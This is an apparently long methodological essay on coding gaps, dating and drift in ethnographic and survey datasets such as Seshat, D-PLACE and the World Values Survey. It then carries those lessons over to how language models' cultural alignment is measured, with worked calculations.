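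Only one of the 12 regions, the Middle Yellow River Valley in China, had a known absence before its first known presence, and even that absence was disputed. The code was for the late Shang and relied on Eno, whose view Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues describe as a minority one. Savage replied that changing the code would make no difference, because the late Shang state was nearly as complex as its successor.

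### The retraction and the second analysis

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the letter in 2021. They accepted that they should have entered "absent" or "inferred absent" in the databank where the evidence justified it, instead of converting unknown values during the analysis. They then published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021), with revised codes and a more direct test of causes. They report that it still supports their main finding that the largest increases in complexity come before moralizing gods. A companion analysis, summarised by the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, attributes the link between the two mainly to warfare, supported by the resources to wage it.

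The new codes come with written reasons. Seshat Databank's *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward Reviewed Data Tables* divide the old yes-or-no variable into several questions. For Latium, the region around Rome, the answers before about 500 BCE include:

- **Inferred absent:** that morality was the gods' main concern. The coders reasoned backwards from later Roman sources and from neighbouring cultures.
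- **Inferred present:** that gods punished particular offenders. Related oath formulas in many Indo-European languages suggest that people had long expected gods to punish oath-breakers.
- **Unknown:** that punishment came after death.

In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022) still considered the question unresolved. They charged that Seshat had replaced most of its missing values with "inferred absences" that had no basis in the record. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) replied that these critics had overlooked more than 400 pages of narratives and coding tables. They also said they had left the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta coded as "unknown" because the evidence didn't support an inference either way.

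Turchin and colleagues also tallied their experts' judgments of religions that grew up within a single culture rather than being founded on a revelation. Nine had no supernatural punishment for wronging other people, 16 had a limited amount and two had a lot. In four cases, the experts had too little information or disagreed too much to reach a judgment. Turchin and colleagues now code Hawai'i as having some such belief from 1000 CE, long before Europeans arrived, as the critics had said.

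The charge that Seshat simply relabelled its gaps therefore seems too sweeping, but some of Seshat's inferences have little support. It codes a broad range of punishments as "inferred absent" in Latium from 3600 to 510 BCE solely on the basis of continuity with later periods. In a sample taken once a century, that one assumption would supply about 31 observations. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues had found similar copying in the original data, where 110 codes for the Middle Yellow River Valley rested on 16 separate observations.

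In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward* (Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), the Seshat team answered three critiques of the original letter and still found no decisive role for moralizing gods. The two sides now disagree mostly about how far historians can infer a people's beliefs from those of later or neighbouring peoples. A reader who rejects one of those inferences can at least find it, change it and run the analysis again.

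### When silence is evidence

Beheim and colleagues show what a researcher has to assume in order to treat every silence as an absence:

1. If every unrecorded case is an absence, then no society has the practice without a record of it.
2. Every society that has the practice must therefore have a record of it.
3. So the probability of a record, given that the practice exists, must be 1.

Hardly any source is that complete, but silence can still be informative when the source would probably have mentioned the practice. Suppose that half of all societies have some practice and that writers never mention it where it doesn't exist. Where it does exist, a long study of one society would have a 90% chance of mentioning it, and a short travel account of another would have a 10% chance. Neither text mentions it.

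- For the society with the long study, the probability that the practice exists is (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9%.
- For the society with the travel account, it is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 47%.

A coder could reasonably enter "inferred absent" for the first society. For the second, silence has barely changed the initial estimate of 50%, so the accurate code is "unknown".

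The error is worse when reporting rates correlate with the variable under study. Suppose 100 large societies are described in long studies and 100 small ones in travel accounts, and half of each group has the practice. If the long studies mention it in about 90% of the societies that have it and the travel accounts in about 10%, coders will find it in about 45 large societies and five small ones. If they treat silence as absence, the practice will look nine times as common in large societies, although it is equally common in both groups.

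An earlier study of human sacrifice in Austronesian cultures used a rule that fits this condition. Its coders entered "absent" only if a source explicitly denied the practice, or if a substantial description of the religion contained no evidence of it. Slingerland and colleagues also advise codebook writers to explain when a coder may infer an absence.

The writer's attitude matters as well as the length of the text. Beheim and colleagues cite a missionary who lived among the Abipón of Paraguay and wrote a book that covers their religion. He was a poor judge of it, since he considered them too "slow, dull, and stupid" to have any idea of a creator. Partly because of his account, both the *Ethnographic Atlas* and the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample record the Abipón as having no high god.

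Coders can also avoid the problem by recording evidence for and against a trait separately. Lightner, Heckelsmiller and Hagen (2021), in *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures*, did this for 547 passages about local experts such as healers. A 1 for prestige meant that the passage contained evidence that experts had prestige, and a 0 meant only that it contained no such evidence. They recorded evidence of low status under a second variable, "anti-prestige".

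Their figures on sex depend heavily on the denominator. Women appear as experts in 42% of the passages that identify anyone's sex, but in only 19% of all the passages, because 55% don't identify it. The 19% figure alone might suggest that expertise was overwhelmingly male.

### Gaps in AI value datasets

The same distinctions apply to AI value datasets, although this is an inference, since the Seshat dispute was not about AI. The most visible gaps are missing countries. NormAd and the latest round of the World Values Survey each leave out more than a hundred countries, so average scores from either dataset don't measure how well a model serves people in those places.

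Gaps within a country are easier to overlook. A survey team may leave out a question about sex or politics because it would be dangerous or illegal to ask. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for agreement with people's answers on seven ordinary questions and 0.5 on three sensitive ones. Its average is 0.78 in a country where interviewers asked all ten, but 0.9 in a country where they asked only the seven. The model seems to fit the second country better because nobody tested it on the sensitive questions there. A developer should compare the countries on the questions they share and publish the number of questions omitted in each.

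A refusal is different, because the interviewer did ask. Imagine that 600 of 1,000 people call a practice unacceptable, 200 call it acceptable and 200 refuse to answer. Among those who answered, 75% disapprove. Among all 1,000, the figure could be from 60 to 80%, depending on what the 200 who refused think. If it is risky to approve of the practice openly, the true figure is probably nearer 60%. The World Values Survey's data files use separate negative codes for "don't know", "no answer" and "not asked", so a developer can report such a range. A developer who forgets to remove those codes before calculating an average may include a −2 as if it were an answer on a scale that starts at 1.

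Web data may also omit the most widely shared norms, because people may not bother to write them down. CultureBank searched partly for posts about culture shock, which favour whatever surprises visitors. Suppose half of all countries expect guests to take off their shoes. Someone posts about the rule in 10% of the countries that have it, and visitors complain about shoes indoors in 30% of the countries that don't. If a developer finds no posts about shoes indoors for a country, the probability that it has the rule rises from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 56%. The developer would do better to ask people from that country directly.

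Forced choices hide missing knowledge too. Suppose ten annotators must answer yes or no to whether guests have to bring a gift to a certain ceremony. Four have attended one and know that gifts are required. The other six have never been and guess, so about three of them say yes. The dataset then shows a split of about 7–3, which looks like disagreement about the norm, although everyone who knew the answer agreed. The cultural consensus model might detect the guessing over many questions, but offering "I don't know", "people here disagree" and "this doesn't apply" as answers is simpler.

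### Filling gaps with a model

A developer with a half-complete table could have a language model fill in the missing values. Statisticians call this imputation, and there is nothing wrong with it in principle. The usual safeguard is to fill each gap several times with different plausible values, as Whitehouse and colleagues did for complexity, and see how much the results vary. If a model estimates a 70% chance that a norm exists in each of 100 countries, about 70 of them should have it in each completed copy of the table. Entering the most likely answer every time would give the norm to all 100.

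Developers can test an imputation method by hiding some known entries and checking how well it recovers them. The Seshat team did this for complexity by removing one region at a time. But the test is informative only if the hidden entries resemble the ones that are actually missing. For moralizing gods, a program that always answered "present" would have been right on 96% of the known values, but that score would not have shown how accurate it was on the 490 unknown ones. Similarly, a model that predicts survey answers well on questions people were free to discuss may do badly on those a survey team had to leave out. Models that code ethnographies also tend to report features that aren't there, so their errors in a value dataset may not cancel out.

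Filled values need a label that stays with them when someone copies the dataset. Seshat's "inferred absent", with its written reason, is a good starting point. For an entry that a model supplied, the label could include:

- why the value was missing, such as a refusal or a question that nobody asked;
- the model's estimated probability for each answer, not only the likeliest one;
- the model's name and version, the date, and the entries or texts it used;
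- whether a person from the group has checked it, and whether that person saw the model's answer first.

Filled-in values shouldn't go into the answer key of a test. If one model supplies a country's missing norms and another model scores well on them, the score shows that the two models agree, even though people in that country may think something else. In training data, a developer could give filled-in values less weight and replace them as soon as someone has asked the people concerned.

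## Entries that go out of date

An entry that was right when a coder made it can later become misleading for two reasons. Practice drift happens when people change what they do or believe after someone has recorded it. Code drift happens when a new coder, edition or survey round gives the code a different meaning, even if the people haven't changed.

A change in what people do and a change in how researchers count it can look the same in a table. Suppose one study finds that 40% of married men in a district have more than one wife, and another finds 25% thirty years later. Men may be marrying fewer women, or the first team may have counted every man who had ever had two wives at once, while the second counted only those who had two on the day of the visit.

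### The ethnographic present

Anthropologists have traditionally described the people they studied in the present tense, however long ago the fieldwork was. They call this the ethnographic present. "A borrower on Faanakkar bows his head and asks forgiveness" is an example. Caughey was on the island in 1968, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether anyone there has done it since.

Sometimes the present tense refers to an even earlier period. Many ethnographers in early twentieth-century North America interviewed elderly people on reservations about life in their youth. The ethnographers then described that life as if it were still going on, and left out the schools, churches and wage work on the reservations.

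The best-known critic of writing ethnography in the present tense is the anthropologist Johannes Fabian. In *Time and the Other* (1983), he pointed out that ethnographers talk with their informants as contemporaries but then write as though the informants belonged to another age. He called this the "denial of coevalness". It makes people seem to have no history, so any change looks like the loss of their real culture. Kirsten Hastrup defended the present tense in 1990, arguing that ethnographers' knowledge comes from an encounter that an ordinary past-tense history would misrepresent.

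For a coder, the more practical objection is that the present tense hides the date of a description. If a missionary described a people's marriages in 1880 and an anthropologist described their farming in 1930, a coder who reads both in the present tense may put them in one row, even though the people may never have married and farmed in those ways at the same time.

### Putting a date on each entry

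The usual remedy is a focal year, the date to which a coded entry is meant to apply. Murdock and White gave every society in their sample a focal year, but they thought a society can take generations to adjust its other customs to a change. So even a society's entries for a single year include some customs that fit together and others left over from earlier conditions. Coders could cautiously use observations from slightly before or after the focal year, but they had to give their reasons.

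D-PLACE extends the focal year to the individual data point. Each one has a tag with the latitude and longitude, focal year, language and source. The dates matter because they vary a good deal. Kirby, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *D-PLACE*, give the focal years for the *Ethnographic Atlas* and for a dataset on hunter-gatherers that the archaeologist Lewis Binford compiled:

| Focal year | *Ethnographic Atlas* (1,291 societies) | Binford (339 societies) |
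|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 3% | 2% |
| 19th century | 25% | 63% |
| 1900–1950 | 69% | 22% |
| After 1950 | 2% | 11% |
| Missing | 1% | 2% |

D-PLACE's builders decided not to merge Binford's data with the Atlas, even though about two thirds of Binford's societies are in both. The two compilers often used different categories and rules, and they often described different times or places under the same name. For example, the Chumash of California have a focal year of 1800 in the Atlas and 1860 in Binford's data.

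The Pumé of Venezuela show how merging entries can mislead, although their entries differ mainly by place rather than date. The Atlas describes a group living by a river and puts fishing at 10% of their subsistence. Binford relied more on work with a group on the savanna and put it at 53%. Averaging the two figures gives about 32%, which is wrong for both groups. D-PLACE links the two entries with a shared identifier and lets users decide whether to merge them.

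The D-PLACE team also found that some codes had changed when the datasets were copied. The people who first computerized the data used punch cards, so they merged or dropped some of the codes and simplified the definitions. The team re-entered the Atlas tables from the more than 20 journal articles in which Murdock had published them. It now releases the data in numbered versions, such as version 3.2.1 of the Atlas (D-PLACE, 2025), so researchers can cite the exact codes behind a result.

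A focal year shows when an entry was true, but not when it stopped being true.

### Carneiro's trait lists

Robert Carneiro, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, wanted to know whether societies tend to acquire traits such as temples, taxation and metalworking in a regular order. In the 1960s and 1970s he and his colleagues marked hundreds of such traits as present or absent in more than a hundred societies. He concluded, for instance, that religious practitioners generally came before craft specialists, and craft specialists before laws about who may own luxuries.

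Carneiro published his results but not the data, and he died in 2020. Hrnčíř, Forkel and Gray (2026), in *Carneiro’s global dataset of cultural traits in ethnographic and historical societies*, have now digitised two editions from the coding sheets in the museum's archive. They found the pluses and minuses mostly intact, but much of what a reader needs to interpret them is missing:

- They found no codebook, only brief descriptions of the traits.
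- Only the historical cases, such as New Kingdom Egypt, have a focal year.
- Undergraduates apparently did most of the coding, but many sheets don't name the coder.
- A minus may mean that a source denied the trait or that the coder found nothing about it, so Hrnčíř and colleagues advise reading it as "absent or no evidence".

The definitions also changed between editions. The fourth has 354 traits and the sixth has 618. Of the fourth edition's traits, 162 reappear with identical wording, 164 reappear with slightly different wording, and 28 don't reappear. The two editions share 49 societies. If a society's code for a trait changes from minus in the fourth edition to plus in the sixth, Carneiro may have reworded the trait, found a better source or corrected a mistake. The reworded traits alone account for about 8,000 pairs of codes (49 × 164) that nobody can safely compare.

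Hrnčíř and colleagues couldn't use the sheets for six societies, including the Ainu and the Maori. Those sheets give only numbers, without descriptions, and have 617 items, while the list of traits has 618. Presumably someone had added or removed a trait. Without knowing which one, a reader can't tell what any of the later numbers refer to.

Practice drift probably did less harm to Carneiro's project than code drift, because he chose traits that societies keep once they have them. A trait marked present in 1850 would usually still be present in 1900, though one marked absent might have appeared by then. Norms don't accumulate this way. People can drop a rule about obedience or modesty and take it up again, so both "yes" and "no" entries go out of date.

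The same losses could occur in an AI value dataset, though this is an inference. A developer who rewords the annotation guidelines between two releases but keeps the column name has done what Carneiro did. The annotators will have moved on, and nobody will be able to ask them what they thought "acceptable" meant. Hrnčíř and colleagues suggest recoding a sample from the sources before using the old lists, which is good advice for inherited datasets in general.

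### Checking the Atlas against people's descendants

Since nobody can go back to 1920 to check an ethnographer's account, Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021), in *Tabulated nonsense?*, compared the *Ethnographic Atlas* with what the descendants of its societies say about themselves. (The title comes from a phrase the anthropologist Edmund Leach used to dismiss this kind of data.) They matched household surveys of about 790,000 people in 43 countries, conducted between 1986 and 2016, to 317 societies in the Atlas by language. The respondents were women, since the surveys are mainly about the health of women and children.

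Twelve topics appeared in both sources. For most of them, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues compared women in the same country and estimated how much their answers differed when the historical code was one standard deviation higher.

| Atlas variable | What women reported | Difference | Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples live with husband's kin | Living that way (7% of women) | +0.8 points | 310 |
| Couples live with wife's kin | Living that way (5%) | +0.2 points | 310 |
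| Men have several wives | Being in such a marriage (29%) | +2.1 points | 272 |
| Reliance on herding | Owning animals (58%) | +4.2 points | 240 |
| Reliance on farming | Owning farmland (62%) | +0.4 points, unclear | 236 |
| Length of sexual abstinence after birth | Length of abstinence | +0.12 SD | 85 |
| Age at weaning | Length of breastfeeding | +0.003 SD, unclear | 40 |
| Insistence on virginity | Thinking it important (93%) | +0.8 points | 24 |
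| Preference for sons | Preference for sons | +0.04 SD | 19 |
| Wife beating common | Violence from a partner (27%) | +4.4 points if coded "common" | 16 |
| Age gap between spouses | Age gap | +0.12 SD | 14 |

SD means standard deviations of the women's answers, and "unclear" marks estimates that could easily be zero. The result for virginity is also uncertain, because its range included zero in a second version of the calculation. The twelfth subject was location, and half of the women with data lived within 168 kilometres of the centre of their ancestors' homeland.

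These effects are small, partly because the outcomes are for individuals, and women in the same society differ a great deal. Their consistency is more impressive, since every association was positive, even for private matters like abstinence after birth. The ethnographers were typically European men and the respondents were women in Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the two groups are unlikely to have made many of the same mistakes.

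The harder question is how accurate the codes were. Suppose that errors in the coding have nothing to do with how societies changed afterwards, and ignore errors in the modern survey. Then, across societies,

correlation found = accuracy × persistence

Accuracy is the correlation between the code and what people did in the focal year, and persistence is the correlation between what they did then and what their descendants do now. A correlation of 0.36 between the code and what the descendants do now could come from excellent coding and rapid change (0.9 × 0.4), or from poor coding of something that hardly changed (0.4 × 0.9). A positive correlation therefore requires some accuracy and some persistence, but doesn't show how much of each.

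Since neither factor can be greater than 1, accuracy in this example must be at least 0.36. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues reason this way when they call their associations a lower bound on the value of the ethnographies. This is fair, but it can fail if both sources share an error. If an ethnographer recorded the rule that couples abstain for two years, and women today also report the rule instead of what they did, the match shows only that the rule survived.

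Weak associations are just as ambiguous. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues suggest that male ethnographers may have had little idea how long women breastfed, or that breastfeeding may have changed greatly over the past century. For farming, they point out that the survey question covers only land ownership, so the two variables may not measure the same thing. On virginity, nearly all the women gave the same answer, which left little variation for the old codes to predict.

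More data could separate some of these explanations. When two ethnographers visited a people in the same decade, how closely their accounts agree is evidence of how accurate they are. The household surveys cover thirty years, so a researcher could also measure how quickly each practice is changing now and check whether the Atlas does badly at predicting the fast-changing ones. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues use the word "informative" in their conclusion, and until someone does this work, that word describes the Atlas better than "accurate" does.

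### Obedient children

The World Values Survey shows drift more directly because it has asked some of the same questions for forty years. One asks people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, from a list that includes obedience. Strictly, this measures a value rather than a norm, but it concerns how people should bring up children, and the answers have changed a lot. *Parenting priorities* (King's College London, 2023) gives the figures for the three Western countries, and *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) gives those for Pakistan.

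| Country | Share choosing obedience, earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 50% (1998) | 11% (2022) |
| United States | 39% (1990) | 21% (2017) |
| Australia | 39% (2005) | 19% (2018) |
| Pakistan | 32% (first survey) | 49% (latest survey) |

Britain's 1998 figure was a peak, which makes the fall look steeper, but support for obedience in the UK still dropped from 42% in 1990 to 12% in 2022. The deaths of older people don't fully explain the decline, because support also fell from 56% to 24% after 1999 among Britons born before 1945. A developer therefore couldn't update an old entry just by adjusting for the ages of people alive now.

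Pakistan moved the other way, so no single correction for an entry's age would suit every country. Jackson and Medvedev found that differences between countries on this question grew by 42% between 1981 and 2022. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* reports 28% growth across all 40 questions in their analysis, and says the divergence remained when they limited the sample to countries that had taken part in the same waves.

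But some of the change may be code drift. According to IHSN's *World Values Survey 1995-1998, Wave 3* (2021), a page in an international catalogue of survey data, interviewers in 1981 used a different format from the one introduced in 1990, which drew substantially more mentions. If a new format raises every country's figure by a fifth, two countries at 20% and 40% become 24% and 48%, and the gap between them grows by a fifth although nobody has changed their mind. The format change could have inflated the 42%, but it can't account for the whole result, because Jackson and Medvedev also found divergence between the 1990s and the 2000s in a fixed set of 33 countries.

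The list of qualities changed too. In waves 4 and 5 it had ten entries instead of eleven, and wave 6 left out good manners, which 84% of Australians chose in 2018. If an option that popular disappears and everyone who would have chosen it picks something else, the other options gain about eight percentage points each on average. Australia's 39% dates from wave 5, so part of its fall may come from the change in the list. Britain's two figures come from waves 3 and 7, so the shorter lists can't explain its drop of 39 points.

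A survey team that has to change a question can measure the effect by giving the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the rest. Suppose 40% chose obedience in the previous wave. In the new wave, 30% choose it in the old version and 24% in the new one. Of the apparent 16-point drop, 10 points are real and 6 come from the change to the question. AI developers could do the same whenever they revise their annotation guidelines, though they would have to label some items twice.

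### The latest wave and the next one

The latest completed wave of the World Values Survey is the seventh, which covers 2017 to 2022. The European Values Study, its partner survey, reports that a final update in April 2024 added 2022 data for Uzbekistan and 2023 data for India. The eighth wave began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand. The World Values Survey (2025) planned to run it until 2026 in more than 80 countries.

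The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis commissioned interviews with 1,200 people in the spring of 2025 and published provisional findings that July in *World Values Survey Wave 8* (2025). The UK team, however, received funding to run its survey in 2026, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in the first country only in December 2025. Developers still depend on wave 7 to compare many countries.

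A survey wave can't stand in for a focal year because countries are surveyed in different years. Wave 7 has American answers from 2017 and British ones from 2022. If British support for obedience fell at a steady rate after 1998, it dropped about eight points between 2017 and 2022, more than the usual sampling error of around three points for a survey of 1,000 people. A dataset that labels both countries "wave 7" will make some of that change over time look like a difference between cultures. Developers can avoid this by storing the year of fieldwork for each country.

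Extending old trends to estimate values until new data arrive would be risky. If British support for obedience kept falling at its average rate since 1998, it would reach zero by 2029. Trends can also reverse. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) found that American support for LGBTQ rights has dipped since 2022 after a long rise, although most Americans still back same-sex marriage.

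### Models trained on text from many years

A language model learns from text written over many decades, and much of that text has no reliable date. Some evidence suggests that this affects models' answers to factual questions. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Bowen Zhao and colleagues asked models questions whose answers change from year to year. Llama 2, whose training text ran into 2022, mostly gave answers that had been correct around 2019. Llama 2 is an old model, and current systems can often search the web for recent facts.

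Models may also reproduce outdated norms, and the problem could be worse there, though this is conjecture. Thousands of new pages name a new president, but hardly anybody corrects the old etiquette guides when people in a country stop expecting children to obey. Ethnographies may be especially misleading because of the ethnographic present, the convention of describing a society in the present tense whatever the date of the fieldwork. The statement that an island's people "live with the wife's lineage" gives neither a model nor a human reader a way to tell whether they still do.

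Developers could test whether a model keeps periods apart by putting the year in the question. For example, they could ask what share of Britons considered obedience especially important in 1998 and in 2022. A model that keeps the periods apart should give the survey results, about 50% and 11%, while one that has blended them might answer 30% for both years. The test works only for questions that a survey has repeated, and a model may have memorised the published figures without applying them when it gives advice.

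### Fixed answer keys

A benchmark's answer key goes out of date as the people it describes change. Suppose a test has 200 questions about manners, and the accepted answers to 20 of them have changed since the developers wrote the test. A model that describes current manners correctly will score 90%, while one that has memorised the old answers will score 100%.

When an answer key records only the majority's answer, a small change in opinion can make it wrong, while a much larger one may not. If 52% of a country approved of something when annotators answered and 48% do now, a change of four percentage points has reversed the correct answer. If approval has fallen from 95% to 55%, the key is still right, though nearly half the country now disagrees with it. Storing the percentages would make both changes visible.

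A benchmark's release date is a poor substitute for a focal year. NormAd came out in 2024, but its stories rest on notes that other people had written earlier. When developers do update a key, they should publish it as a new version and keep the old one, as D-PLACE does, because the old answers remain correct for their own date. (These points about answer keys follow from how such tests work and are not findings about a particular benchmark.)

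### Whether models change the norms

Models may also affect the norms that surveys later record, though the direct evidence is narrow. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The texts written with this assistant leaned towards its view, and so did the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. The experiment shows that a model can shift stated opinions on one topic for a short time.

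Chatbots may be changing what whole countries expect of people, though this is conjecture. If parents in 60 countries ask the same few models how to raise a child and get similar advice, their expectations may grow more alike. That is plausible, but people made similar predictions about film and television, and values in the World Values Survey moved apart during the decades when those media spread.

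Comparing waves 7 and 8 gives something close to a before and after, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after nearly all the fieldwork for wave 7. But the years between the waves also brought inflation, wars and changes of government, and a survey can't separate their effects from those of chatbots. Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people in the same country would help a little, although heavy users are probably younger and better educated to begin with.

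Models could also change survey answers even if people's views stay the same, which would be a new form of code drift. In the 2022 UK survey, 869 of the 3,056 respondents filled in the questionnaire online, with no interviewer present. Anyone answering that way now could ask a chatbot what to put. A survey team could check for this by randomly assigning people to answer online or in person, but it would have to account for people giving more respectable answers to an interviewer.

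## What the data can support when a model is tested or trained on them

Suppose a value dataset is accurate, carries dates and is honest about its gaps, and a model's answers match its entries for Nigeria badly. A developer who decides to retrain the model for Nigerian users is relying on four premises:

1. The entries describe Nigerians correctly.
2. The model's answers reflect a stable tendency, and would be much the same if the questions had a different format.
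3. The model shows the same tendency when Nigerians actually use it, for instance to ask for advice.
4. It would be good for the model to match what most Nigerians think.

Ethnographic method mainly helps establish whether the entries are correct, so the other three premises need separate evidence. An anthropologist can find out what people on Chuuk expect of a borrower, but has no special way of telling whether a chatbot's answer would change if the options were reordered.

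### How an alignment score is computed

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Their measure is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

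similarity = 1 − √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)]

Here p is the model's probability for an option, q is the share of people who chose it, and m is the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answer in common. A country's score is its average similarity over all questions.

A survey might ask people in two countries whether it is acceptable to marry against their parents' wishes, and a model asked the same question might always answer "it depends".

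| | Acceptable (1) | It depends (2) | Unacceptable (3) | Average answer | Similarity to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2 | |
| Country A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Country B | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2 | 0.13 |

For Country A, m is 5%, 90% and 5%. The model's half of the sum is ½ × log₂(1/0.9), or 0.076. The country's half is ½ × (0.1 × log₂ 2 + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 2), or 0.032. They add up to 0.108, whose square root is 0.33, so the similarity is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67.

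All three average answers are exactly 2. On a score based on averages, the model would match both countries perfectly, although nine out of ten people in Country B gave a different answer.

The Jensen-Shannon measure detects that difference, but a real person from Country B who always says "acceptable" would score only 0.41 for similarity to her own country, because one person can't reproduce a divided population. The score therefore measures how well a model imitates a whole country's spread of answers, which may not be what anybody wants from a model that gives advice. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested often concentrated its probability on one answer far more than any population did. When they asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

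In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Yan Tao and colleagues worked with averages. They took ten survey questions, on subjects such as trust, God and abortion, and used a standard procedure that condenses a country's ten average answers into two coordinates. One coordinate runs from survival to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular ones. The model answers the same questions, gets its own point on this map, and its score for a country is the straight-line distance between the two points:

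distance = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

Tao and colleagues measured GPT-4o, by now an old model, at a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Telling it to answer as a person from Jordan reduced its distance from Jordan to 0.36, but telling it to answer as a Finn increased its distance from Finland to 2.43.

Prompting a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality can also produce a caricature. When Durmus and colleagues told their model to answer as a Russian, it rated sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russians.

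Even the choice of measure can change a result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found only a weak correlation between two common measures, mean-squared distance and KL divergence (a close relative of the Jensen-Shannon distance). The results also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and whether it gave one answer or many. Libovický recommends letting the model reason, sampling dozens of answers and reporting several measures.

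### Would the model give the same answer again?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used five leading models of the time to test three assumptions behind scores like these. They call these assumptions stability (answers don't depend on trivial features of the test), extrapolability (a model's fit with a culture on a few topics predicts its fit on others) and steerability (a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given culture).

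One stability test asked each model 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, reversing the order of the options and requesting sometimes an option's number and sometimes its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of the 15 countries in the data have a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

They also tested models less directly, by having them rate job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Having a model write an explanation before its rating had a large effect on some contrasts (0.77 for long-term versus short-term thinking) and almost none on others (0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy).

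To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions and then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did little better than chance. This was true of the human survey data as well as the models' answers, so the difficulty isn't specific to models. We can't reliably predict what Jordanians think about saving for the future from what they think about hierarchy. The model results are also hard to interpret because each model role-played only 13 of the 65 countries, so a difference between two models could be mistaken for a difference between two countries.

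To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries, then measured how far the answers were from the real national averages. That distance was 6.14 times the typical distance between two countries' averages with a prompt from earlier research, and 1.94 times with a prompt that software had optimised. They conclude that people from one country are a better stand-in for people from another than a model is.

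This comparison seems a little unfair to the models, because averaging removes individual differences and so brings national averages close together. To use invented figures, if people typically differ from their own country's average by 0.3, and two countries' averages typically differ by 0.15, a real citizen would get a ratio of 2. Khan and colleagues don't report ratios for individual people, but the optimised prompt may have done about as well as one ordinary person. The 6.14 is hard to explain this way.

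Khan and colleagues' last experiment is probably the most useful to anyone designing a test. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of 11 countries when they forced the model to choose a side, but when they added "no preference" as an option, it chose that every time.

Khan and colleagues think the three assumptions fail in general but may hold in particular cases, so they don't call such tests worthless. They want researchers to register their designs in advance and try to disprove their own results.

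### Noise, rankings and the middle of the scale

Some researchers have since tried to work out which results survive. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put Tao and colleagues' ten questions to 12 models, in 30 versions of the prompt that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question, they calculated

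noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread across models

If a model's answers vary by 0.3 between repeats and 0.9 between prompts, and the models' average answers vary by 1.0, the ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0, or 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences being measured. This was true in 49 of the 117 cases where the ratio could be calculated. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues had found between GPT-4o and Jordan.

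One broad finding held up. Ten of the 12 models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four from Chinese developers, fell on the self-expression side. The other two refused certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, gave no rating for homosexuality or abortion under any prompt, and these are two of the questions that separate countries most.

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread among models, not among countries. The ratio could therefore be high if all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, even if Jordanians gave an obviously different one. This makes it a good test of whether researchers can tell two models apart, but a poorer test of whether they can tell a model from a country. Nguyen and Ahmad also stress that passing this test would show reliability but not validity.

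Comparisons between models look more promising. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action, and recorded how often 20 models chose the more secular or more emancipative one. They varied the topic and the model's assigned role and, for 11 models, also the language and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The models' ranking was more stable than chance would predict under every change, mainly because the models at the top and bottom stayed there. Some in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

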